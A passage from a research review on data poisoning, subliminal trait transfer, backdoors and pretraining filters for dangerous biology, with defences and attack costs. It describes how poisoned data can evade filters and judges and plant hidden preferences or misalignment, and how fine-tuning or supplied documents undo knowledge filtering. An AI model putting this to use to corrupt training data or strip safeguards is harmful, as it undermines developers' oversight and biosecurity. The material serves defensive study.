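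Removing examples had smaller effects. When Paulo and colleagues removed a random 20% of the wrong advice, the misalignment rate barely changed. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it from 45% to 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. A filter that catches only the least influential bad examples could therefore make the model more misaligned, at least when no good examples replace them.

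The influential examples were somewhat more likely to be overconfident and clearly wrong. In one, the assistant tells a would-be copywriter to skip courses and rely on a spellchecker. A low-scoring example recommends a beginner's Excel class to an experienced business analyst, which is unhelpful but not really malicious. Overconfidence and obvious wrongness explained only part of the difference. The low-scoring examples also taught the narrow task less well, so some of them may just have been less effective training examples.

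Even an excellent detector of bad advice may not pick the best examples to remove. The researchers compared attribution with WildGuard, a classifier that recognises harmful text, on a dataset that was half good and half bad examples. Given one of each, WildGuard scored the bad example higher 99.98% of the time, and attribution did so 91.7% of the time. Yet removing the 20% of examples that attribution scored highest left the model slightly less misaligned than removing WildGuard's top 20%.

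However, attribution is hard to use as a filter because the developer first has to train a misaligned model and know which questions reveal the problem. The scores also carry over poorly to other models. Rankings of the examples had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between two training runs of the same model, but the correlation between different models was sometimes negative.

### What a percentage target guarantees

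If 30% of the advice in a fine-tuning set is bad, a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate reduces the bad share to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.665), or about 4.3%, by the formula from the first section. That is well below the shares at which Wang and colleagues or Ouyang and colleagues saw general misbehaviour. If the developer's model, subject and good examples are similar to theirs, the model will probably behave well on ordinary questions.

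But in a set of 6,000, 4.3% is about 259 bad examples, more than Bowen and colleagues used to teach models to help with harmful requests. The bad examples the filter misses may also cluster, as they do with planted documents. If all 259 were about repairing boats, and the set had 65 good examples on that subject, 80% of the boat-repair advice would be bad. The whole set would meet a 5% target, but the model could still misbehave whenever someone mentions a boat.

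A separate limit for each subject and format would rule out this case. Developers could also test the model with prompts that imitate each source of training data. Both measures work only for groupings the developer has thought of, and a limit is of little use if the filter can't recognise the bad examples. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, discussed in the next section, reports that even number sequences generated by a misaligned model can pass on its misalignment to a model trained on them.

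## Can a filter recognise harmful data by reading it?

Filtering by content assumes that what makes a document harmful to train on is visible in its text. This assumption is reasonable for dangerous knowledge, since a model can hardly learn a laboratory procedure from a paper that doesn't describe it. It is less reasonable for preferences and habits, because a document's effect on these also depends on which model trains on it and what else is in the training set.

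### Data that looks bad

When the harm is visible, modern filters can find nearly all of it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried two filters on datasets that other researchers had built to corrupt a model. One flags documents containing words that are unusually common compared with a reference dataset. The other uses OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini to read and judge the samples.

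| Dataset | Bad samples caught by word counts | Harmless samples removed | Bad samples caught by judge | Harmless samples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a nonsense word as trigger | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Facts about Hitler that lead a model to imitate him | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.07% |
| Planted behaviour involving Israeli dishes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clean data | – | 3.6% | – | 7.8% |

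For the Hitler and dishes datasets, the researchers gave the judge a full description of the attack, which a real developer wouldn't have. Without such a description, the judge still caught every backdoor sample, but it also removed 6% to 8% of the harmless samples.

Earlier filters did much worse. For *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 examples to classify texts as positive or negative. They poisoned 100 of these examples by labelling negative texts that mentioned James Bond as positive. The model then misclassified 92.8% of negative texts about Bond. Models tend to have a high loss, or prediction error, on wrongly labelled examples, so the researchers removed the examples with the highest loss. To remove half of the poison, they had to discard 6.3% of the training set, or about 315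 examples, of which some 265 were harmless. After retraining, the model still misclassified 35.2% of negative texts about Bond, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 3.0%.

The filter's performance also depended on when the loss was measured. The filter used the loss from a model that had made two passes over the data. After six passes the model had learned the poison too, and catching half of it would have meant discarding 53.2% of the set.

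Wan and colleagues also poisoned a model with 100 correctly labelled examples, chosen because they were hard for another model to classify. Someone checking each label would have found no errors, but the attack succeeded 55.6% of the time.

### Traits passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described a case in which a filter that reads the data seems to have nothing to find. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on them. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more often than a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. They call this subliminal learning. The effect also appeared when the training data was computer code or written reasoning, and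 when the trait was misalignment. The screening was strict enough to remove 23% to 38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

Other researchers have since replicated the effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and extended it from animals to politicians (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*). Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers after training on numbers from an ordinary teacher, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Trump.

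The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from an ordinary teacher's. Its AUC was 0.53, meaning that, given one sequence of each kind, it would tell which was which about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Data that looks this similar can still have an effect because training adds up differences too small to see in any one document. Suppose the trait raises the frequency of some number from 1% to 1.1%. A single sequence containing that number would hardly look suspicious, but 10,000 sequences of ten numbers would contain it about 1,100 times instead of 1,000, a difference of more than three standard deviations. To notice this, a developer would need clean output from the same model for comparison and would have to pick the right pattern out of a great many.

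Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, make this precise. For a sequence r, they define a preference gap:

gap(r) = log P(r | owl prompt) − log P(r | neutral prompt)

A single sequence's gap can be positive or negative, but the average over everything the owl-loving teacher writes is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This average is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the prompt changes the teacher's output at all. In experiments, a sequence's gap only weakly predicted the immediate effect of training on it, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. When the sequences were sorted into ten groups by gap and a student was trained on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's movement towards the trait was 0.77 to 0.85. A filter that examines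 one sequence at a time therefore has very little evidence about that sequence's effect.

### Does the student have to be a copy of the teacher?

Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on anything the teacher produces moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified version of the argument takes a teacher whose parameters differ from the student's by a small amount δ. For a given input, let J be the matrix showing how the outputs change when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

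η · Jᵀ(Jδ)

The overlap between this change and δ is

δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whether the input was about owls or arithmetic. If the two models started from different parameters, they would have different matrices. The product would then no longer be a square and could be negative, so the step could move the student away from the teacher.

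The theorem covers only one small step, while fine-tuning takes many. Also, in most experiments the teacher gets its trait from a prompt, so its parameters are identical to the student's and δ is zero. Liu and colleagues' argument fits those experiments better.

A shared starting point for teacher and student helps a great deal but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose pretraining they could compare exactly, mostly Pythia models with 160 million parameters and otherwise OLMo models with about a billion. They ran thousands of teacher–student pairs on number sequences and counted the runs in which the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

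| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The medians leave out the runs that failed, so the typical effect between different models was even smaller. One student, however, rose by 61 points although it shared neither starting parameters nor data order with its teacher. Many of the strongest cross-model results in Pythia came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language. Among the OLMo models, which suffered little such damage, the median rise was 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 when they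 had different starting parameters and pretraining text.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. With this method, a student that started from the same model as its teacher had almost no advantage in picking up the teacher's preferences. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Filtering the text can't remove this signal, because it lies in the teacher's probabilities. When the researchers excluded 43 animal-name tokens from the training signal, transfer dropped sharply, though some remained between copies of the same model.

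### Where subliminal learning fails

The effect also varies between models and traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's animal. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues had teachers summarise news stories, and students almost always picked up a preference for whales but never one for giraffes. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) tested five traits using faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Two passed to the student strongly, two weakly and one not detectably.

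In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small added set of parameters. The effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the parameters of a much smaller model, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

Another finding by Nief and colleagues matters more to a developer who plans to test the student. They trained Qwen on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, with a system prompt telling it that it was ChatGPT. The trained model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. This resembles the conditional misalignment described in the previous section, but here the cue was a system prompt unrelated to the trait.

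Researchers also disagree about where in the numbers the signal lies. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher to a random network that scrambles its bias into shifts in the numbers. In this account, only a similarly built student can recover the bias, which would explain why shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. But Tang and colleagues drew new sequences at random, keeping only the frequencies of a teacher's numbers, and still got 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. A check on number frequencies might therefore help with one model but do little for another.

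### A planted preference in ordinary answers

Number sequences are unusual training data, and a developer could leave them out. Draganov and colleagues obtained a similar effect with what looked like short, helpful answers to everyday requests. Each dataset was meant to make a model favour one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers had screened the answers for detectable references to the target. They measured success by asking a trained model, in 50 different ways, to name its favourite.

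Datasets written by Google's Gemma 3 passed the preference to models from other families, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and OLMo 2, while models trained on clean versions showed it at rates near zero. The filters that had caught the earlier attacks flagged less than 6% of the poisoned samples, roughly the same rate as for clean ones. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after different defences, with random removal of a tenth of the samples as the control. The judge was given the target and a description of how the attack worked.

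| Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing cut three of the four rates by half or more, though Draganov and colleagues call even the strongest reductions marginal. Paraphrasing was less effective on the full-sized GPT-4.1, and it raised the rate for the United Kingdom. A classifier trained on samples of the poison itself reduced the Stalin rate to zero but left the other three between 34% and 56%. None of these defences is reliable when the target is unknown.

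If every sample carries a little of the preference, removing 6% of them leaves the dataset just as poisoned. The recall calculations in earlier sections assume that documents can be sorted into bad and harmless ones. Here the bad samples may differ from the rest only on average, so there may be no distinct set of them for a filter to remove. The researchers can't identify the poison either. Because the preference survives paraphrasing and transfers between model families, they suggest that models learn common associations between a subject and subtle choices of wording and framing, but they have not isolated any of these associations.

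### Percentage and failed attempts

The poisoning's success seemed to depend on the percentage of poisoned samples. Two sets that were 40% poisoned worked equally well, though one had 2,000 poisoned samples and the other had 4,000. Unlike Souly and colleagues' backdoor, this preference had no rare trigger, so clean answers could counteract it.

The comparison is not decisive, because the two sets with 40% poison may both have had weak effects, which would look alike under either rule. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), a follow-up post by the same researchers, reports that one half-poisoned, half-clean dataset had no effect. Comparing that dataset with a set of 5,000 potent samples and no clean ones gives better evidence. After training on the all-poison set, the model named the target more than half the time, so adding clean data does seem to have weakened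 the attack.

GPT-4.1 also failed to write an effective pro-Stalin dataset, perhaps because its safety training kept it from adopting the attitude. After training on the same data, Gemma 4 named Reagan only 6% of the time, compared with 96% for Alibaba's Qwen3. The researchers also planted a backdoor that made models favour Catholicism when a request mentioned Reagan, but the reverse backdoor worked much less well. Some datasets made with another technique expressed the preference openly but had less effect than the screened ones. A filter that looks for visible signs of the preference could therefore discard the weaker dataset and keep the stronger one.

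### Controlling where the data comes from

A developer who cannot tell from the text whether data is safe can check who or what wrote it. None of these studies tested a working system for tracing data, so the evidence for this approach is indirect. Tang and colleagues' results suggest avoiding number-like data from models closely related to the one being trained, since the median rise fell from 35.3 points to 0.8 when the Pythia teacher and student shared neither starting parameters nor data order. Some effects depend on the percentage of harmful data, which suggests limiting how much of a fine-tuning set comes from any one source. Neither rule would be enough alone, because Phantom Transfer works across model families and a rare trigger does not depend on a particular percentage.

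The records would also have to go back more than one model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed chains in which each student became the next teacher, and found that a trait passed to the first student faded only slowly. A developer also can't rule out a source as harmful just by testing the teacher. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, two teachers with about equally strong preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on whether the documents used to train the preference into them stated it at the beginning or the end.

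### Comparing trained models

Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the changes that training makes to a model's parameters. They fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher, each for a different task. The skills needed differ from task to task, while the trait should push every copy in much the same direction. Their method, STIFLE, calculates the average change and the scatter of the changes around it, then estimates the trait's direction as

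S⁻¹ · (average change)

where S is the matrix describing the scatter. Suppose the trait contributes 1 unit on average with a variance of 0.01, and a skill contributes 5 units with a variance of 4. The average change points mostly towards the skill. If the two vary independently, applying S⁻¹ divides each by its variance, which gives 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5 7B with animal preferences and ten tasks. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine and removed it from the model's changes. In the cases they tested, some strength of removal eliminated the preference without harming performance on the task. When they instead pushed the model far along the same line, it began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. This lets a developer identify a trait nobody had thought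 to test for.

STIFLE always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also needs several datasets known to come from one teacher, and the researchers have not tried it on backdoors. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC above 0.99 in the setting tested, but only for traits that the model stores in its representation of particular words. For conditional behaviour stored deeper in the network, the paper relies on provenance and governance instead.

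### Questioning the trained model

Draganov and colleagues also examined their models after training. They asked the models simple questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had GPT-5 judge whether the answers seemed odd. GPT-5 judged them odd in 100% of evaluations of a model with a planted preference for Reagan, and in 30% for a clean model. One odd answer is therefore weak evidence of a planted preference, but a developer who repeats the questions and has a clean model for comparison could easily tell the two apart. Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model, hardly distinguished the two models.

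Direct questions were much less effective on models with a backdoor. Nief and colleagues' wolf experiment shows that even an unplanned cue can keep such questions from revealing a trait. Testers should at least repeat their questions under every system prompt used in training.

### Intervening during training

Liu and colleagues limit how far the student moves towards the trait during training. They track this movement using a fixed set of test answers. Training proceeds normally while the movement stays within a narrow range, and outside that range a penalty grows with the square of the excess. With number sequences from a misaligned teacher, this lowered the share of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. The developer has to know which trait to track. They also mention a related method, BLOCK-EM, which suppressed misalignment in short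 training runs, but the misalignment later returned, apparently by another route through the network.

Stopping training early requires no knowledge of the trait. Wan and colleagues' poisoned examples took longer to learn than the ordinary ones, so when they stopped after two passes over the data instead of ten, the attack's success rate fell from 92.8% to 21.4%, and accuracy fell by 4.5%. Training for ten passes in smaller steps reduced the success rate to 29.9% but lowered accuracy by 8.0%. Draganov and colleagues also trained for only two passes, yet their models acquired the planted preferences. Their main datasets had about ten times as many examples, nearly all poisoned, so the preference was not a rare exception that the model would learn last.

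## Does a filtered model stay ignorant once it is fine-tuned or given documents to read?

Once an open-weight model is public, its developer can no longer monitor its training, and anyone can fine-tune it on the text that the filter removed or put that text in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tried both on their filtered biology models. Filtering withstood fine-tuning far better than other safeguards did, but it gave almost no protection when the prompt included the relevant passage.

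### Fine-tuning on the removed subject

In the fine-tuning attack, the researchers trained each model on the papers behind WMDP-Bio for up to 10,000 steps, with 16 passages per step. This came to two passes over the papers, or 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times, twice changing all the model's parameters and twice using LoRA. The filtered models learned some of the missing biology, but O'Brien reports that they still scored well below the unfiltered model at the end.

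Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that recovering the lost performance in the same experiment took up to 10,000 steps, which makes it sound as if the attack fully succeeded. O'Brien's account is probably more reliable, because he was one of the original study's two lead authors.

The published scores are averages over the four runs, and a real attacker would keep whichever run worked best. But the researchers trained on the papers used to build the test, an advantage few attackers would have.

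Their attack was unusually long, processing 160,000 examples. Among the ten earlier studies they list that tried to restore this kind of biological knowledge by fine-tuning, the largest processed at most about 64,000 examples (steps times examples per step), and the longest ran for 3,000 steps with one example per step. Longer attacks had seldom been needed, since most post-training safeguards failed within a few hundred steps. Rathi and Radford report a similar advantage for their medical filter. Their filtered models were ten times as robust to fine-tuning as models treated with a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

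The ignorance looks less durable when measured by text prediction instead of quiz questions. In the *DETER* study, a filtered model caught up at predicting medical text after 100,000 tokens, about a three-thousandth of the 305 million in the biology attack. A model can probably learn a field's vocabulary and style, which lowers its loss, long before it learns the facts tested in a quiz. The studies also differ in subject and model, so the choice of measure explains only part of the gap.

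### Why circuit breaking comes undone

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to make it unusable. Let h be the original model's internal activity at some layer when it reads a passage, and h′ the activity after the safeguard has been added. On passages about the unwanted subject, training pushes the overlap

(h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

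towards zero, so that the new activity is at right angles to the old. On ordinary text, training keeps h′ close to h. The researchers did this at six layers, using LoRA. In a stronger version, an adversary disturbs the model's internal activity during training to bring the unwanted knowledge out, and the model learns to resist.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A company that adapted a model protected by circuit breaking to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard accidentally, and an attacker could remove it without finding any dangerous text.

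This difference makes sense if circuit breaking changes how the model uses its knowledge but leaves most of the knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues, who compared the effect of fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around abilities that remain underneath. Further training would then only have to undo the wrapper, whereas a filtered model has to learn the facts for the first time.

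Circuit breaking did better than filtering against some other attacks. When the prompt contained 16 solved questions, the models with circuit breaking scored lower than the filtered ones. The researchers also searched for a single change to a model's internal activity that would make it answer 32 sample questions correctly, then applied that change to other questions. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount but had little effect on the completion test, so it may have brought out a general skill at choosing among answers. Models with both safeguards resisted these attacks better than models with either one.

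### The price of an attack

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier tests, but it costs little. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one attack would cost less than $100. They assume that the 17 hours on two graphics processors, mentioned earlier, covered all four runs. Each run would then take 34 / 4 = 8.5 processor-hours, which at $5 an hour is $42.50, or about $50 with some rounding up. If each run took 17 hours, it would use 34 processor-hours and cost $170. Even that is only about 0.2% of the roughly 15,600 processor-hours used to train the model in the first place.

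O'Brien and colleagues accept that such a limit would not stop a determined attacker. Anyone able to run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run several thousand. They think good training data may be the greater obstacle. Based on the more than $200,000 it cost to make the WMDP datasets and tests, they estimate that suitable data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of experts' time. At $20,000, the data would cost at least a hundred times as much as the computing.

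Extra training steps also help an attacker less and less if they repeat the same papers. But the estimate is rough, because the $200,000 covered expert-written questions as well as documents, and an attacker needs only the documents. Actually dangerous material would be harder to assemble than this proxy collection, and nobody has measured how good it would have to be. The researchers released their models and filter code but withheld the removed text as a precaution.

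The cost of data would deter an amateur more than a government laboratory. Someone expert enough to choose the right papers might also need the model less, although it could still save them time.

### When the missing data are public

Filtering gives biological models little protection when the removed data are freely available, and many protein sequences are in public databases. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as an ordinary language model learns from text. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of several sizes with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins and about as good at predicting others, and the effect grew with model size.

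The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they predicted viral proteins as well as the unfiltered models did. The table gives the computation this took, in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The prices for the two smaller models are calculated at the rate Maiwald and colleagues used for the largest one.

| Model size | Computation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
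| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The largest model in the table has 20 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its recovery took about 30 to 80 times as much computation. If this trend held, recovery would cost very roughly $10,000 to $70,000 for a model a hundred times larger than the largest one. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. However, three model sizes with one training run each are a weak basis for a forecast, and the share of training tokens needed for recovery did not grow in the same way for Rathi and Radford's language models.

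Harmless data also restored part of the lost ability. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. The correlation between its predictions for viral proteins and the measured effects rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one stayed behind. This qualifies the result with Wikipedia articles, because those articles taught the biology models nothing close to the skill being tested. Fine-tuning on ordinary, permitted biology would have been a harder test of the filtering.

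Evidence on Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers left out viruses that infect animals and plants, is more mixed. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned it on 110 of the missing viral genomes. The fine-tuned model predicted 12 unseen viruses slightly better than a control model fine-tuned on viruses of bacteria, but not by a statistically significant margin. It had an AUC of 0.59 at recognising mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies. Guessing gives 0.5, and a specialised program scored 0.8.

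*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports faster recovery in some cases, such as between species of the same genus. It also reports that a linear classifier could extract relevant information from a genome model's internal features without fine-tuning. A model can therefore score low on its own predictions and still have learned something useful about the missing subject.

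### Giving the model the passage

Fine-tuning puts the missing facts into the model's parameters. It is easier to put them in the prompt, as a search tool does automatically when it fetches a web page. To test the effect of doing this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the removed papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The models answered each question twice, once without the abstract and once with it in the prompt.

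When given the abstract, the filtered models did well. The filter had left their general reading ability intact, as intended, and they could apply it to biology they had never learned.

The difficulty of the questions is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues say that a non-expert should have found them trivial with the abstract at hand, but they asked Claude for challenging questions that needed deep understanding and solid background knowledge. If most were easy, the test shows only that a filtered model can find a stated answer in a short text, not that it could combine twenty papers into a working procedure or detect an error in one of them.

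Circuit breaking did help here. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking often failed to answer even when the answer was in the prompt. To use a fact it has just read, a model still has to process that fact internally, and circuit breaking disrupts that processing for the whole subject. But this would also hinder a vaccine researcher who gave the model a paper to summarise.

None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The fine-tuning disables circuit breaking, and the text provides the facts that the filter kept out. Fine-tuning on harmless data is enough to do this, so an attacker might not need a specialised dataset, only the right document for each question. That would weaken the argument that the data an attacker needs are expensive, though O'Brien and colleagues' result for the combined attack does not show how little fine-tuning is enough.

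They give two reasons why this may be less of a problem. First, someone who can search for a dangerous paper could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is more convincing when the person needs a single fact than when they are working on a long project and don't understand the papers. Second, a company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a restricted library for vetted scientists and to nothing dangerous for everyone else. Anthropic's GRAM allows a similar choice by adding or deleting a module.

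### Wei and O'Brien on whether filtering is worth it

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, publicly explained why the company had decided against filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons. He granted that real ignorance would be valuable because it would still protect against someone who tricked the model into answering or stole its parameters. But when Anthropic removed only text directly about such weapons, the effect on the models' abilities was relatively small. Removing more gave mixed results, and he thought effective filtering would probably remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to weaken as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering that kind of data too, but this did not give it enough assurance.

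These objections are connected. Suppose a harmful task depends on ten facts, eight of which are in ordinary textbooks and two only in specialised papers. If a narrow filter removes those two, a model with a search tool need only look up two facts. A broad filter could remove all ten, but removing the textbooks would hurt students and drug developers far more than the attacker.

O'Brien replied that such accounts are useful but that Wei had left out most of what an outsider needs to judge the result. He asked how much harmless knowledge Anthropic's models had lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, and whether the filter was a simple word list or a more careful method. He also asked whether the company had tested models with textbook-style questions or practical tasks, and whether it had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

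He was particularly interested in the replacement text because, in his own project, replacing the removed documents with general biology had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. If Anthropic didn't make a similar replacement, it may have overestimated how much filtering harms a model's scientific knowledge. His models kept their scores on school and college biology tests, but those scores are weak evidence of whether a model can help with research.

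O'Brien also suggested training one filtered model for nearly all users, then training a copy of it further on the removed text for registered biologists. The proposal depends on a filtered model being able to learn the subject later, which is also what makes an open-weight model vulnerable.

Wei and O'Brien disagree partly because they have different kinds of model in mind. Anthropic runs Claude on its own servers and can screen every conversation with Constitutional Classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Wei prefers these because the company can update them when someone finds a way around them. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on screening, because users run the model on their own machines and can remove the screening along with any training to refuse. As O'Brien argued, the model's ignorance is then one of the few protections left.

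Wei's other objections still apply to open-weight models. O'Brien's own experiment showed that filtered models could use text they were given, and people can connect an open-weight model to a search engine as easily as a closed one. Filtering is most useful where an attacker cannot easily find the removed documents or would not recognise them.

### How separable is dangerous knowledge?

Whether a filter has to damage useful science probably depends on the field. Viral proteins were fairly separate from other proteins. When Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data, the average loss on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.008. In a model with 650 million parameters, removing only some viral families mostly affected predictions for those families. The model seems to have learned about each family mostly from that family's own examples.

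Harmful and harmless writing about biology is probably harder to separate, because papers on many subjects describe the same methods. This may be why Chen and colleagues' stricter filters mostly reduced their models' harmless knowledge. Wei thought filtering might work better for text with few beneficial uses, such as papers on how developers control untrustworthy AI systems.

A more capable model might also work out missing facts from general science, as their discoverers did. None of the filtering experiments has shown this. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models in the protein experiments, as it had in the medical models and in Anthropic's comparison with GRAM, but none of these models had more than 5 billion parameters. The studies also mainly measured how well a model predicts text or sequences. They did not give a model hours to reason about a problem, which is when it would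 be most likely to reconstruct the missing facts.

### What developers have disclosed

Some commentators have said that Anthropic filtered Claude Opus 4's training data to keep the model below the ability level that requires the company's stricter "Safety Level 3" protections, and that the attempt fell short. Anthropic's documents support part of this. O'Brien and colleagues list the model's system card, Anthropic's report on testing the model, among documents that mention filtering out harmful content. They also quote Anthropic as saying it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that it activated the protections as a precaution. These statements do not establish that the filter was meant to keep the model below the threshold, or how much knowledge it removed.

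A similar claim, that OpenAI had obtained negative results from filtering, is harder to confirm. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI and other developers mentioned filtering without giving precise details of how they had checked the result. Without a comparison between filtered and unfiltered models, readers can't check whether filtering worked.

The developers of biological models have been more specific about what they leave out. Evo 2's developers name the class of viruses they excluded. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, say they removed viral sequences and others on an official list of dangerous agents and toxins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, ESM3-open's developers also showed that the model had become much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins.

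In its 2026 account of Beam, Reflection AI describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data. It does not report how much it removed or any test of what the filtering achieved. The company says future filters will include detection tailored to individual harms, which implies that Beam's did not specifically target dangerous biology.

Reflection AI gives much more detail about post-training. In the company's own tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Because Beam is an open-weight model, users can train this behaviour away. The company also rates Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", meaning it adds no material risk beyond that of comparable open models. A model could meet that standard and still know a great deal of dangerous biology, if comparable models knew as much.
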